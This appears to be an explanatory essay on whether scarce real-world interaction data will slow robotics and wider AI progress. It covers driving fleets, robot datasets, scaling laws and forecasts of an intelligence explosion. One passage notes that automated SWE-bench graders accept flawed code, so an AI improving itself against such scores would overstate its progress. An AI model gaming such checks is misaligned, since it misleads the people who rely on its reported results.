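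Waymo paid for its own test fleet and started much more slowly. It took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year for the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Yet it is far ahead in driverless miles. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million such miles in February 2023, and the company counts 271.3 million through June 2026. It adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By September, it offered driverless rides in 13 metropolitan areas, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

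Tesla's count of driverless miles starts on 22 January 2026 (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026). Tesla announced 380,000 miles in July (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026) and a million in early September (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). By 24 November the count was about 6 million.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
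|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles before the driverless count | At least 20 million over 11 years | Over 7 billion over five years, supervised by owners |
| Start of the driverless count | First million reported in February 2023 | January 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | About 6 million by late November 2026 |

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not determine whether this included supervised rides. It probably did, because otherwise the fleet would have driven 4 million driverless miles in eight days, at more than six times the average daily rate of the previous five weeks.

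Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said safe driverless operation at scale may need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla passed that total in 2026, and its driverless mileage grew quickly later in the year, which loosely fits his estimate. But Waymo reached driverless service with a small fraction of that distance, so the mileage needed depends heavily on the rest of the system.

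Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits detailed maps, the use of lidar and radar alongside cameras, and a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This resembles Goldberg's approach, though Waymo has an interest in defending expensive equipment that Tesla does without. Waymo also says that replacing many specialised modules with fewer, larger models has helped it use its data.

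### How much of the driving is useful

Neither company publishes the share of its miles that improves its software. Tesla's total comes from mileage and driving-mode data that the cars send when they park, so it does not measure how much video Tesla keeps or trains on. About 40% of the miles were in cities, where crossings and pedestrians provide more to learn from than an empty motorway does. The total also includes miles driven by old versions of the software.

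Waymo uses an automated critic to search millions of road miles a week for poor driving, so engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. The critic also examines tens of billions of simulated miles. If that is also a weekly total, Waymo simulates thousands of miles for every one it drives. It considers simulation necessary because a fleet cannot encounter every rare event on the road. Its simulated traffic reacts to the car instead of replaying a recording.

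Serious failures also become rarer as the cars improve, which leaves developers with fewer accidents to learn from. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At Waymo's rate, 50 million miles contain about 34 injury crashes, some of them caused by other drivers. Tesla reported no injuries in its first 3.1 million driverless miles.

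Paid work and useful data do not always go together. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty car earns nothing, but it meets the same traffic and may record equally useful data.

Driving experience does not transfer completely even between cities. Before launching in Madrid, where it plans to arrive in 2027, Waymo will have people drive its cars to map the streets, then test the cars with specialists. Kitchens and workshops differ from one another much more than roads do, since roads have common rules and markings wherever they are.

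### What 10,000 robots could record

If 10,000 robots each recorded ten useful hours a day, they would produce

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 365 = 36.5 \text{ million hours}$$

a year. That is about 36 times the largest collection any company claims to have, and those recordings were made without robots. At this rate, a fleet could record the equivalent of Goldberg's 100,000 years in 24 years.

If all of the robots sorted parcels, at about seven seconds each, they would handle 19 billion parcels a year. The recordings would cover boxes, bags and tubes of every size, worn labels, crushed corners and many ways a suction cup can lose its grip. They would not show a robot folding a towel, turning a tap or handing someone a cup. ABC-130K, the open dataset of robot demonstrations, has less than a ten-thousandth as many hours, but it covers 195 tasks.

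Data from the fleet might still help robots learn related jobs. Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them, which Goldberg describes as a very different skill. But Epoch AI warns against assuming that robots can transfer skills to new tasks and settings, because they have rarely been shown to do so. Lin and colleagues found that extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, so further hours in the same warehouses are unlikely to teach a robot much about kitchens.

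The same number of robots could collect far more varied data if they did 100 different jobs, with 100 robots on each. Each job would then have up to 100 workplaces and 365,000 hours of recordings a year, more than GEN-0 used for all its training. However, the chicken-and-egg problem returns for every new job, because customers won't pay for a robot until someone has made it useful at that job.

People would also have to check the robots' work unless software could do it reliably. If each attempt took five minutes, the fleet would make 438 million attempts a year. Labelling them all at ten seconds each would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 people working full time. A company could afford that, or label only a sample, but resetting scenes and correcting mistakes would take much longer than ten seconds. Robots doing paid work would need less resetting, since the next parcel arrives without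 anyone preparing it.

### How fast the fleet could grow

Manufacturers already build enough robots for a fleet of 10,000. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robot arms. Humanoid production was doubling every six months and arm production about every eight years, but the humanoid trend starts from very few machines and may not last.

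The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, is the closest limit on how many humanoids can be built. Existing production could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any of the scarcest types. Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. In their scenario of a surge in demand at the end of 2027, much of 2028 would go into adding capacity, because new factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

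The last column below shows what one year's output would record if every robot worked ten useful hours a day.

| Production | Robots a year | Hours recorded a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2025 | 16,000 | 58 million |
| Humanoids, limit set by current reducer supply | 500,000 | 1.8 billion |
| Robot arms, 2025 | 570,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Humanoids at the end of 2030, clearly achievable after a surge in demand | 1.5 to 3 million | 5.5 to 11 billion |
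| Humanoids at the end of 2030, plausible after a surge in demand | 5 to 10 million | 18 to 37 billion |

At the higher levels, a fleet would record more data in a few months than general-purpose robots need in total, by most estimates. But the surge in these scenarios happens because robots can already do most manual work. The figures therefore show how quickly the loop could grow once the starting problem is solved, but not when it will be solved.

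For now, a shortage of paid work that robots can do limits how much data they can supply on the job. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids go to research or marketing because they can do little useful work. In China, many may have gone to government-backed training centres, which pay people to operate the robots.

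## Would each new generation of models take longer to supply with data?

A company that trained one policy on a million hours of recordings might want ten million hours for the next and a hundred million for the one after that. If it records about two million hours a year, it will need nearly five years to reach ten million and then almost half a century to reach a hundred million. The argument that robotics will slow down like this has three premises:

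1. Data limits robots more than computing power or hardware does.
2. Each generation of models needs several times as much data as the one before.
3. Data collection cannot grow as fast as the need for data.

The wait keeps getting longer only if all three are true. If robot hands are the real obstacle, for instance, more recordings won't produce a much better robot, however quickly people collect them.

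### Does data limit robots more than computing power?

Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models typically use about 1% as much computing power, or compute, to train as frontier AI models. The estimate comes from trend lines that end in August 2025, and the line for robots is based on only 14 models. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 5%. The newest robot models included date from June 2025, and Epoch AI left out systems such as Gemini Robotics because it could not estimate their compute.

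Even the 1% overstates the compute used to learn from robots, because it includes training any language or vision model that a robot policy builds on. The largest training effort specific to robotics, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, took about $10^{23}$ calculations. xAI's language model Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 5,000 times as many.

Many of the best manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train frontier models and have far more compute than they use for robots. Epoch AI concludes that scarce data is a key constraint, but it bases this on correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary, not on measurements of the effect. It adds that hardware may also play a role. Laboratories may also limit model size because a robot needs its next command within a fraction of a second, and a very large model may be too slow.

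Collecting data seems to take much longer than training on it. Generalist says its system can train on 6.85 years of recordings in a day. At that speed, it would get through the 10,000 hours the company collects each week in about four hours. Yet Generalist claims that data no longer limits robotics. That claim fits its smallest policies, which stopped improving, but not its larger ones.

Data is not the only limit on some models, because compute still matters. *RoboJEPA*, a 2026 paper on world models for robots, fits a scaling law that relates prediction error to training compute. It uses the formula that, when fitted to models with up to two billion parameters, best predicted the errors of models with four and eight billion. But lower prediction error may not mean that robots fail less often at physical tasks.

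### The case that robots lack touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that most humanoid projects are collecting the wrong data. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text after engineers had found good ways to capture and represent them. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound wave a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, store it and play it back.

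The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

Robot hands are also crude by comparison. Most have two parallel fingers or a suction cup, and Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a stake in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather back humanoids.

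The woman eventually lit the match, which suggests that fingertip sensation matters more for speed and reliability than for doing the task at all. However, she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her fingers, and video does not record those forces. In Nvidia's EgoScale experiment, robots that learned mainly from video made good progress on delicate tasks such as drawing liquid into a syringe, but did not do them reliably. Missing touch data may be one reason.

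If Brooks is right, the data shortage is worse than it looks from the total hours, because developers will have to record many tasks again once they have better sensors. A panel held by the Chinese business site Huxiu in August 2026 also blamed sensors, rather than models, for the lack of touch data. Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026) mentions early touch datasets of about 3,000 hours. Touch data would need about two and a half rounds of tenfold growth to reach a million hours and match today's largest video collections.

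### The debate over whether data is enough

In May 2025, six roboticists debated at a conference in Atlanta whether data will "solve" robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL, where three of the speakers work, published its own account, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physical models work well in controlled settings but break down outside them. Her team fits volunteers with sensors that record muscle movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they cook. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program.

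Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them a system may work and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety matters. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Animesh Garg favoured combining models with data, and Tedrake also said robots will probably need both.

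Someone can agree with Billard about the shortage and still doubt that more data alone will produce a dependable robot. The debate therefore gives little reason to reject the premise that data is a limit now, though it does give reason to suspect there are others.

*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post about the debate, sides with data "eventually". It credits the recent surge in robot learning to cheaper ways of collecting demonstrations. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about what a single laboratory arm used to cost. If cheaper collection did cause the surge, that suggests a lack of demonstrations had been holding researchers back. The post also predicts that people will reach a limit on how much they can collect, after which robots will have to improve by practising on their own.

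### How data needs grow with compute

The idea that each generation needs ten times the data comes from language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and the amount of training text. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so doubling the model's parameters requires twice as many training tokens.

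The total follows from a common approximation for training compute:

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. If $N$ and $D$ grow in proportion, $C$ grows with $D^2$, so

$$D \propto \sqrt{C}.$$

With 100 times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result with a model called Chinchilla, after which the rule is usually named. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the training data. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

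A hundredfold increase is a reasonable approximation of one generation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 68 times as much compute for GPT-4 in 2023 as for GPT-3 in 2020.

The square-root rule is not fully settled. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that data should grow only with $C^{0.27}$, which would mean 3.5 times the data for 100 times the compute. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other teams have since confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but one of them found that the best balance depends on data quality, because a model of a given size needs fewer tokens when the data is better.

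Two studies have tested the rule on systems that act. For *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat video game. They trained some models to predict the next image and others to predict the player's next action, then checked some of the results on 14 days of robot data from RT-1. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that the best model size ($N$) grows 1.5 times as fast as the data ($D$). If $N \propto D^{1.5}$, then compute ($C$) follows $C \propto D^{2.5}$, so $D \propto C^{0.4}$.

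| What the model learns | Exponent for data | Data needed with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text (Chinchilla rule) | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Driving | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| The next game image, with 256 tokens per image | 0.51 | 10.5 times |
| The next game image, with 540 tokens per image | 0.37 | 5.5 times |
| The player's action, with 540 tokens per image | 0.68 | 23 times |
| The player's action, with one input per image | 0.34 | 4.8 times |

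The factors for the player's actions, 23 and 4.8, come from different fitting methods. Fitting both the same way gives 23 and 11.5, so the factor depends on the model's design as well as the fitting method. Ten is a reasonable middle value, but nobody has established it for robots.

### Does the rule apply when data is scarce?

The Chinchilla rule is for developers who have as much data as they want and must decide how to spend their compute. Pearce and colleagues likewise made sure their models never trained on the same recording twice. *Mind to Hand* notes that robot developers, by contrast, often have a limited supply of robot data and a fixed model size, set by the task or by an existing model they build on. For its own policy, it therefore fitted a formula for scarce data instead of working out how to divide compute between model size and data.

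In this situation, a developer can train a new generation before it has ten times the data, by training longer on the recordings it has or by adding text, simulation and video. Repetition helps only up to a point. Pearce and colleagues cite evidence from language models that up to four passes over the same data are almost as good as new data. A robot developer that has made only one pass over its recordings might therefore gain the equivalent of four times the data, but it can do so only once.

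According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), robot trajectories are highly correlated, so much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. For example, ten images from one second of wiping a table look nearly the same. If new recordings resemble the old ones, a developer may need well over ten times the hours to get ten times the information.

Better selection has the opposite effect. Peng Pai, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, told the Huxiu panel that driving 100 kilometres on an ordinary road with hardly any pedestrians may teach a model almost nothing. A plastic bag outside a food market in the morning rush may teach it more, because lidar and cameras can give conflicting readings of whether the bag is an obstacle. He also said that many estimates of how many hours robots need are converted from language models' token counts, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute them. The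 same criticism applies to the tenfold rule.

Robot experiments give some support for this. On the curves fitted to the large pretraining experiments, ten times the data roughly halves the failures. A company that wants each generation to fail half as often as the last would then need about ten times the data each time, whatever the compute-optimal balance is.

### Why longer tasks may need more data

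Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described another reason for data needs to grow. Her 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI uses the term *effective horizon length* for the amount of experience a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If a model needs $n$ samples and each takes a horizon of $H$, the total experience is

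$$T = nH.$$

Training can compare each of a language model's predictions with the next token, so the horizon can be very short. The horizon is much longer for a robot that learns only from the result of a whole job. The table shows how much experience a million samples would take.

| What the robot learns from | Horizon | Experience for a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Each second of a demonstration | 1 second | 278 hours |
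| The result of loading a dishwasher | 10 minutes | 167,000 hours |
| Whether a repotted plant is alive after two weeks | 2 weeks | 336 million hours |

If each generation took on tasks ten times as long and needed ten times as many samples, it would need a hundred times as much data as the one before.

In practice, the horizon can be much shorter than the task. A policy that imitates demonstrations has a recorded action to learn from at every step, even if the whole job takes an hour. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method also avoids waiting for the final result, because it scores each stretch of movement. When a result takes two weeks to appear, as with a repotted plant, the robot can repot thousands of others in the meantime, so the delay adds calendar time but little robot time.

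These shortcuts work less well when the early signs are misleading or when small errors build up over a long task. Longer tasks will therefore probably need more data, but there is no good reason to assume the amount grows in proportion to their length.

### When the wait grows and when it levels off

Suppose a developer has $D$ hours, needs $k$ times as many for the next generation, and collects $c$ hours a year. At a constant rate, the wait is

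$$T = \frac{(k-1)D}{c}.$$

The data company Micro1 says it collects about 1.92 million hours of video a year. At that rate, going from one million hours to ten million would take $9/1.92 = 4.7$ years. Going from ten million to a hundred million would take $90/1.92 = 47$ years, and each further tenfold increase would take ten times as long as the one before.

Now suppose that annual collection grows by a factor of $g$ every year. After $t$ years, the developer has added

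$$\frac{c\,(g^t-1)}{\ln g}$$

hours. Setting this equal to $(k-1)D$ gives the wait for the first step. Later, both the total and the yearly collection are larger, and most of the total consists of recent recordings. The wait then approaches

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

If $k=10$ and collection triples every year, this is $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1 years. Each case in the table starts with one million hours already collected and collection at Micro1's current rate.

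| Growth in collection | 1 to 10 million hours | 10 to 100 million | 100 million to 1 billion | Eventual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 years | 47 years | 469 years | Grows tenfold each time |
| 30% a year | 3.1 years | 7.1 years | 8.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Triples every year | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

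If data collection grows by a fixed percentage each year, the wait for each new generation's data eventually levels off, though the wait will be long if the percentage is low. If a company instead adds the same number of collectors each year, the wait keeps lengthening, because the total amount of data grows roughly with the square of time and each tenfold increase takes about three times as long as the last.

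The eventual wait also depends on $k$. If collection triples every year, $k$ values of 4.8 and 23, as in the video game study, give eventual waits of 1.4 and 2.9 years. If longer tasks raised $k$ to 100, the wait would be 4.2 years.

### Learning more from each hour

Better *sample efficiency* means that a policy reaches the same level of skill with less data. If new methods make every recording, old or new, worth $s$ times as much each year, the eventual wait becomes

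$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln s}.$$

If collection triples and efficiency doubles each year, a tenfold step takes about 1.3 years. Even if the collection rate never grew, doubling efficiency each year would keep the wait for each step from exceeding 3.3 years. A developer that started with one million hours and collected at Micro1's constant rate would take 1.4, 2.2 and 2.6 years for the first three steps.

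If a new method makes data ten times as valuable, but only once, the developer can skip one tenfold increase in data, and the later waits grow as before.

In the introduction to *Rhoda AI*, an interview with the robotics company of that name, Koetsier says the company cut robot training from more than 10,000 hours to between eight and ten. A true thousandfold gain would be worth three tenfold steps. However, Koetsier also says that the robots learn physics from internet-scale video, which the eight to ten hours do not seem to include. If they don't, much of the gain comes from replacing robot data with video rather than from learning more per hour. The reduction is also the company's own claim, and independent measurements of how fast sample efficiency improves in robotics are hard to find.

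### How fast collection is growing

The largest collections have recently grown faster than in any row of the table above. In November 2025, the largest announced total was GEN-0's 270,000 hours. By September 2026, the AgiBot subsidiary Maniformer had claimed a million, a growth rate of nearly fivefold a year. Nvidia also has a million hours of egocentric video with head and hand tracking, and has released a tenth of it, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post that relays the company's announcement.

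This comparison covers only ten months and involves different companies. Generalist's own collection rate hardly rose between November and April. If it stayed at 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would take almost nine years to go from half a million hours to five million. The records have risen because new companies entered with larger collections.

The amount of data recorded with robots has grown much more slowly. Physical Intelligence had over 10,000 hours for π0 in October 2024, and by June 2026 the largest collection known to have come from robots had about 20,000 hours. That is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take five and a half years.

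According to Epoch AI, compute for the leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. As a rough estimate based on the square-root rule, developers would then need about 2.1 times as much data each year. Human recordings are growing faster than that, and robot recordings more slowly. If developers also used 100 times the compute to catch up with frontier models, they would need a further tenfold increase in data.

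Language model developers expanded their training datasets by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7 each year using existing text. A robotics company has to pay for the same growth by hiring more people or running more robots every year.

Market researchers cited by Yang expect the data collection and labelling industry to grow by only about 30% a year, to at least $10 billion by 2030. If hours of robot training data grew at that rate, a tenfold increase would eventually take almost nine years. But the forecast covers spending on many kinds of data. Robotics could take a larger share, and hours could grow faster than spending if prices fall.

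Tripling every year cannot last indefinitely either. In the model above, it brings the total to a billion hours in just under six years. By then, the developer would be collecting 1.1 billion hours a year, which would take about 2.3 million people filming 40 hours a month, the average for Micro1's workers. At $5 to $20 an hour, their wages would total $5 billion to $22 billion a year. A large technology company might pay that for a product it expected to sell in the millions. The next tenfold step would need 23 million people, and the one after that 230 million.

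Before reaching that point, developers may run short of robot data to go with the human recordings. Xiaomi used about 7,200 hours from its own robots with 100,000 hours of handheld recordings. At that ratio, ten million hours of recordings would require 720,000 robot hours. That is 36 times the largest collection known to have come from robots, and reaching it would take almost nine years at the recent growth rate. But a smaller share of robot data may be enough. In Nvidia's EgoScale experiment, four hours of robot data, matched with human recordings of the same tasks, made 20,000 hours of video much more useful. If small, well-chosen sets of robot data are enough for a wide range of tasks, developers can keep expanding their datasets mainly by recording people. Otherwise, growth will depend on how quickly they can deploy more robots.

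## Could a shortage of interaction data slow AI progress as a whole?

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after the arrival of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and took this as a sign that AI was finding such flaws at scale. That same month, Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which tested general-purpose models on steering a simulated robot arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks.

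AI models can practice software tasks endlessly and have their work scored automatically, which isn't possible for tasks in a real kitchen. If that explains why AI has progressed faster in software than in physical work, the shortage of interaction data could hold back more than robots, because much of the economy consists of work with objects or people.

### What robots could do in early 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, rates the best available robots on 14 tasks. The lowest rating, "early research stage", means that robots have managed only fragments of a task. "Significant limits in lab" means that they have individual skills but are far from practical use, and "validated in lab" means that a robot could plausibly start work. The two highest ratings are for robots already working in limited pilots or in full commercial use.

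| Task | Rating | Reliability | Evidence from new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Thousands of object types, but a fixed layout |
| Inspecting sites underwater | Production | Well above 99%, inferred from years of use | Works in uncontrolled waters |
| Delivering food | Pilot | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | Small zones only |
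| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Not measured directly | Mostly fixed, mapped buildings |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | None |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | New homes and new items |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% for four rigid connectors in open ports; nobody has tried the full task | None |
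| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | 83% for lacing shoes, about 52% across another set of tasks | None |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | No rate; visible spills | None |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | Some parts, in new homes |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | Little |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | One type of plank, with a person driving the screws | None |
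| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single steps, often with ingredients already cut | None |

Loading a dishwasher is part of cleaning a kitchen. A humanoid from the company Figure can load and unload one, add detergent and start the cycle, about 40% more slowly than a person. It handles only larger items, not forks and knives, and Figure has not shown it working in a different kitchen. Rivière and Denain also found no tests of robots loading a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

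Outside the settings they were trained in, robots have done best at folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained its tidying policy on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, the policy did almost as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that data from new places helps more than extra demonstrations in places already covered.

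But the low ratings could have causes besides a lack of data. Rivière and Denain point out that a 10-centimetre error can be harmless when a robot crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse robots also benefit from surroundings designed for them. The ratings date from February 2026, so some may already be too low, and they rely heavily on companies' own demonstrations, so others may have been too high.

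### The case for a slowdown

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thinks missing data will hold back AI well beyond robotics. Many forecasters expect that once AI can do AI research, it will soon produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, argues that this will not happen quickly:

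1. AI systems become good at the things they can practise.
2. For most jobs, AI companies have text about the work but no record of anyone doing it.
3. Learning more from each example does not help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation cannot supply them. An AI system that does not understand a job cannot tell whether its simulation of the job is right, and some of the information depends on choices that customers have not made yet.
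5. Companies will therefore have to put AI to work throughout the economy to get the data, which is slow and expensive.

Programming is an exception because public code archives contain the programs themselves, whereas a cookbook only describes cooking. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

For the fourth step, he cites evidence from SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that the automatic graders accept. If an AI system improved itself using scores like these, it would seem to make more progress than it really made.

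The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra. He argues that developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. His main example is self-driving cars. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, contrasts the decades self-driving cars have taken with the four hours AlphaZero took to master chess.

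Reed calls his claim about the missing data partly a guess. His third step is also weaker than it looks for physical work, because people load dishwashers and stock shelves every day, and anyone with a camera can start recording them. The data does not exist yet, but we can't tell from that whether collecting it would take months or decades. *MolmoB0T* is a partial counterexample to the fourth step, because its policy trained entirely in simulation and could then move real objects, though only in tasks its simulator could handle.

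### How much less data people need

How long it would take to collect enough interaction data depends on how much a model can learn from each hour of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times as many. Patel also notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, and a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

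One reply is that larger models learn more from each token, so a big enough model might match people. Dwarkesh answers with the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper. Apart from a constant, the error of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. If the exponents are equal, the two terms are also equal when a developer divides computing power in the best way. An infinitely large model would remove the first term, so the second could double without raising the total error. The model would then need less data by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$, or about ten if $\beta$ is 0.3. That is far short of the gap between models and people, so closing it would take a different way of learning.

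The comparison with people is less clear for physical skills. By adulthood, a person has also taken in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data. Dwarkesh dismisses this data because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. That is a good argument about general intelligence, but not about driving, which blind people cannot do. Blind people also have years of practice handling objects by touch.

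Dwarkesh concludes that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At 25 miles an hour, Tesla's first 7 billion supervised miles took 280 million hours, or 3,000 times as many, which is consistent with his estimate. But the 20 million miles that Waymo drove in its first 11 years of testing took only 800,000 hours, about nine times the teenager's total. Waymo also relied on billions of simulated miles, so its system learned less efficiently than this suggests, but most of the extra experience came from simulation rather than real driving.

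He also says that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to make robots capable of complex, open-ended work. However, training on that much data has not really been tried. The largest collection known to have come from robots has about 20,000 hours, and no company in the earlier comparison of datasets reported training a policy on more than about half a million hours of any kind.

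Inefficient learning may matter less than the size of the gap suggests. A company pays for training once and can then use the model in billions of sessions, as Dwarkesh acknowledges. He expects this to be enough for common office tasks, where companies can hire experts to write examples. The same reasoning applies to robots, since a million robots can run copies of one policy. But someone still has to collect the data first, which would cause the delay.

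### Forethought's argument that the gap will close

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will come to need much less data. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage. For a robot that loads dishwashers, a shortage of *quantity* means too few recordings like the ones it already has. A shortage of *quality* means the recordings show clumsy loading, and a shortage of *coverage* means they leave out a skill entirely, such as handing a cup to a person.

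The essay expects AI progress to go through three phases:

1. **Scaling.** Companies continue with larger models and more data until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought defines this as the point at which a company would make as much progress using only AI as using only human researchers.
2. **A software intelligence explosion.** AI systems in a data centre design better AI systems, which do the next round of research faster. The amount of computing power stays roughly constant.
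3. **Broad deployment.** AI learns thousands of other jobs from data about each one.

Forethought concedes that data may significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide which experiment to run next. If practice on one research task does not help much with others, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training exercises for most parts of the job.

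Forethought predicts two more obstacles to progress in the second phase. AI will have learned today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but nobody will have written any about the techniques it invents. Forethought calls this a *paradigm tax*. Data quality will also become harder to improve once AI is better than the human experts who now supply the best examples.

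The essay argues that these delays would slow the explosion, but that it would still accelerate. Suppose that without the delays, the first step would take 4 months and the second would take 1. If the delays make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of this phase.

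The conclusion depends on the costs multiplying the length of each step by about the same factor. Waiting for physical results would instead add time to each step. If each step also needed four months of new real-world data, a four-month step would take eight months and a one-month step would take five. No step could take less than four months, however capable the AI became. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming that the second phase needs little physical data. That is reasonable for research on learning methods, since the AI can run those experiments on the computers it already has.

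A reader who commented on Forethought's essay argued that good research judgement about new techniques may itself require learning from few examples. In that case, AI would need human-level sample efficiency before the start of the explosion that is supposed to produce it. The essay answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts that AI learns poorly. Without people, AI could compensate with constant checking and its advantages in speed and numbers. Nobody has yet built a system that could settle the question.

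### From digital to physical learning

Forethought expects that in the third phase, AI will learn real jobs from as little data as people need, or less. It suggests several ways this could happen, including better training methods, generated data, entirely new approaches and *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from material it is given without any change to its parameters. Forethought is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, but expects some combination of these methods to work.

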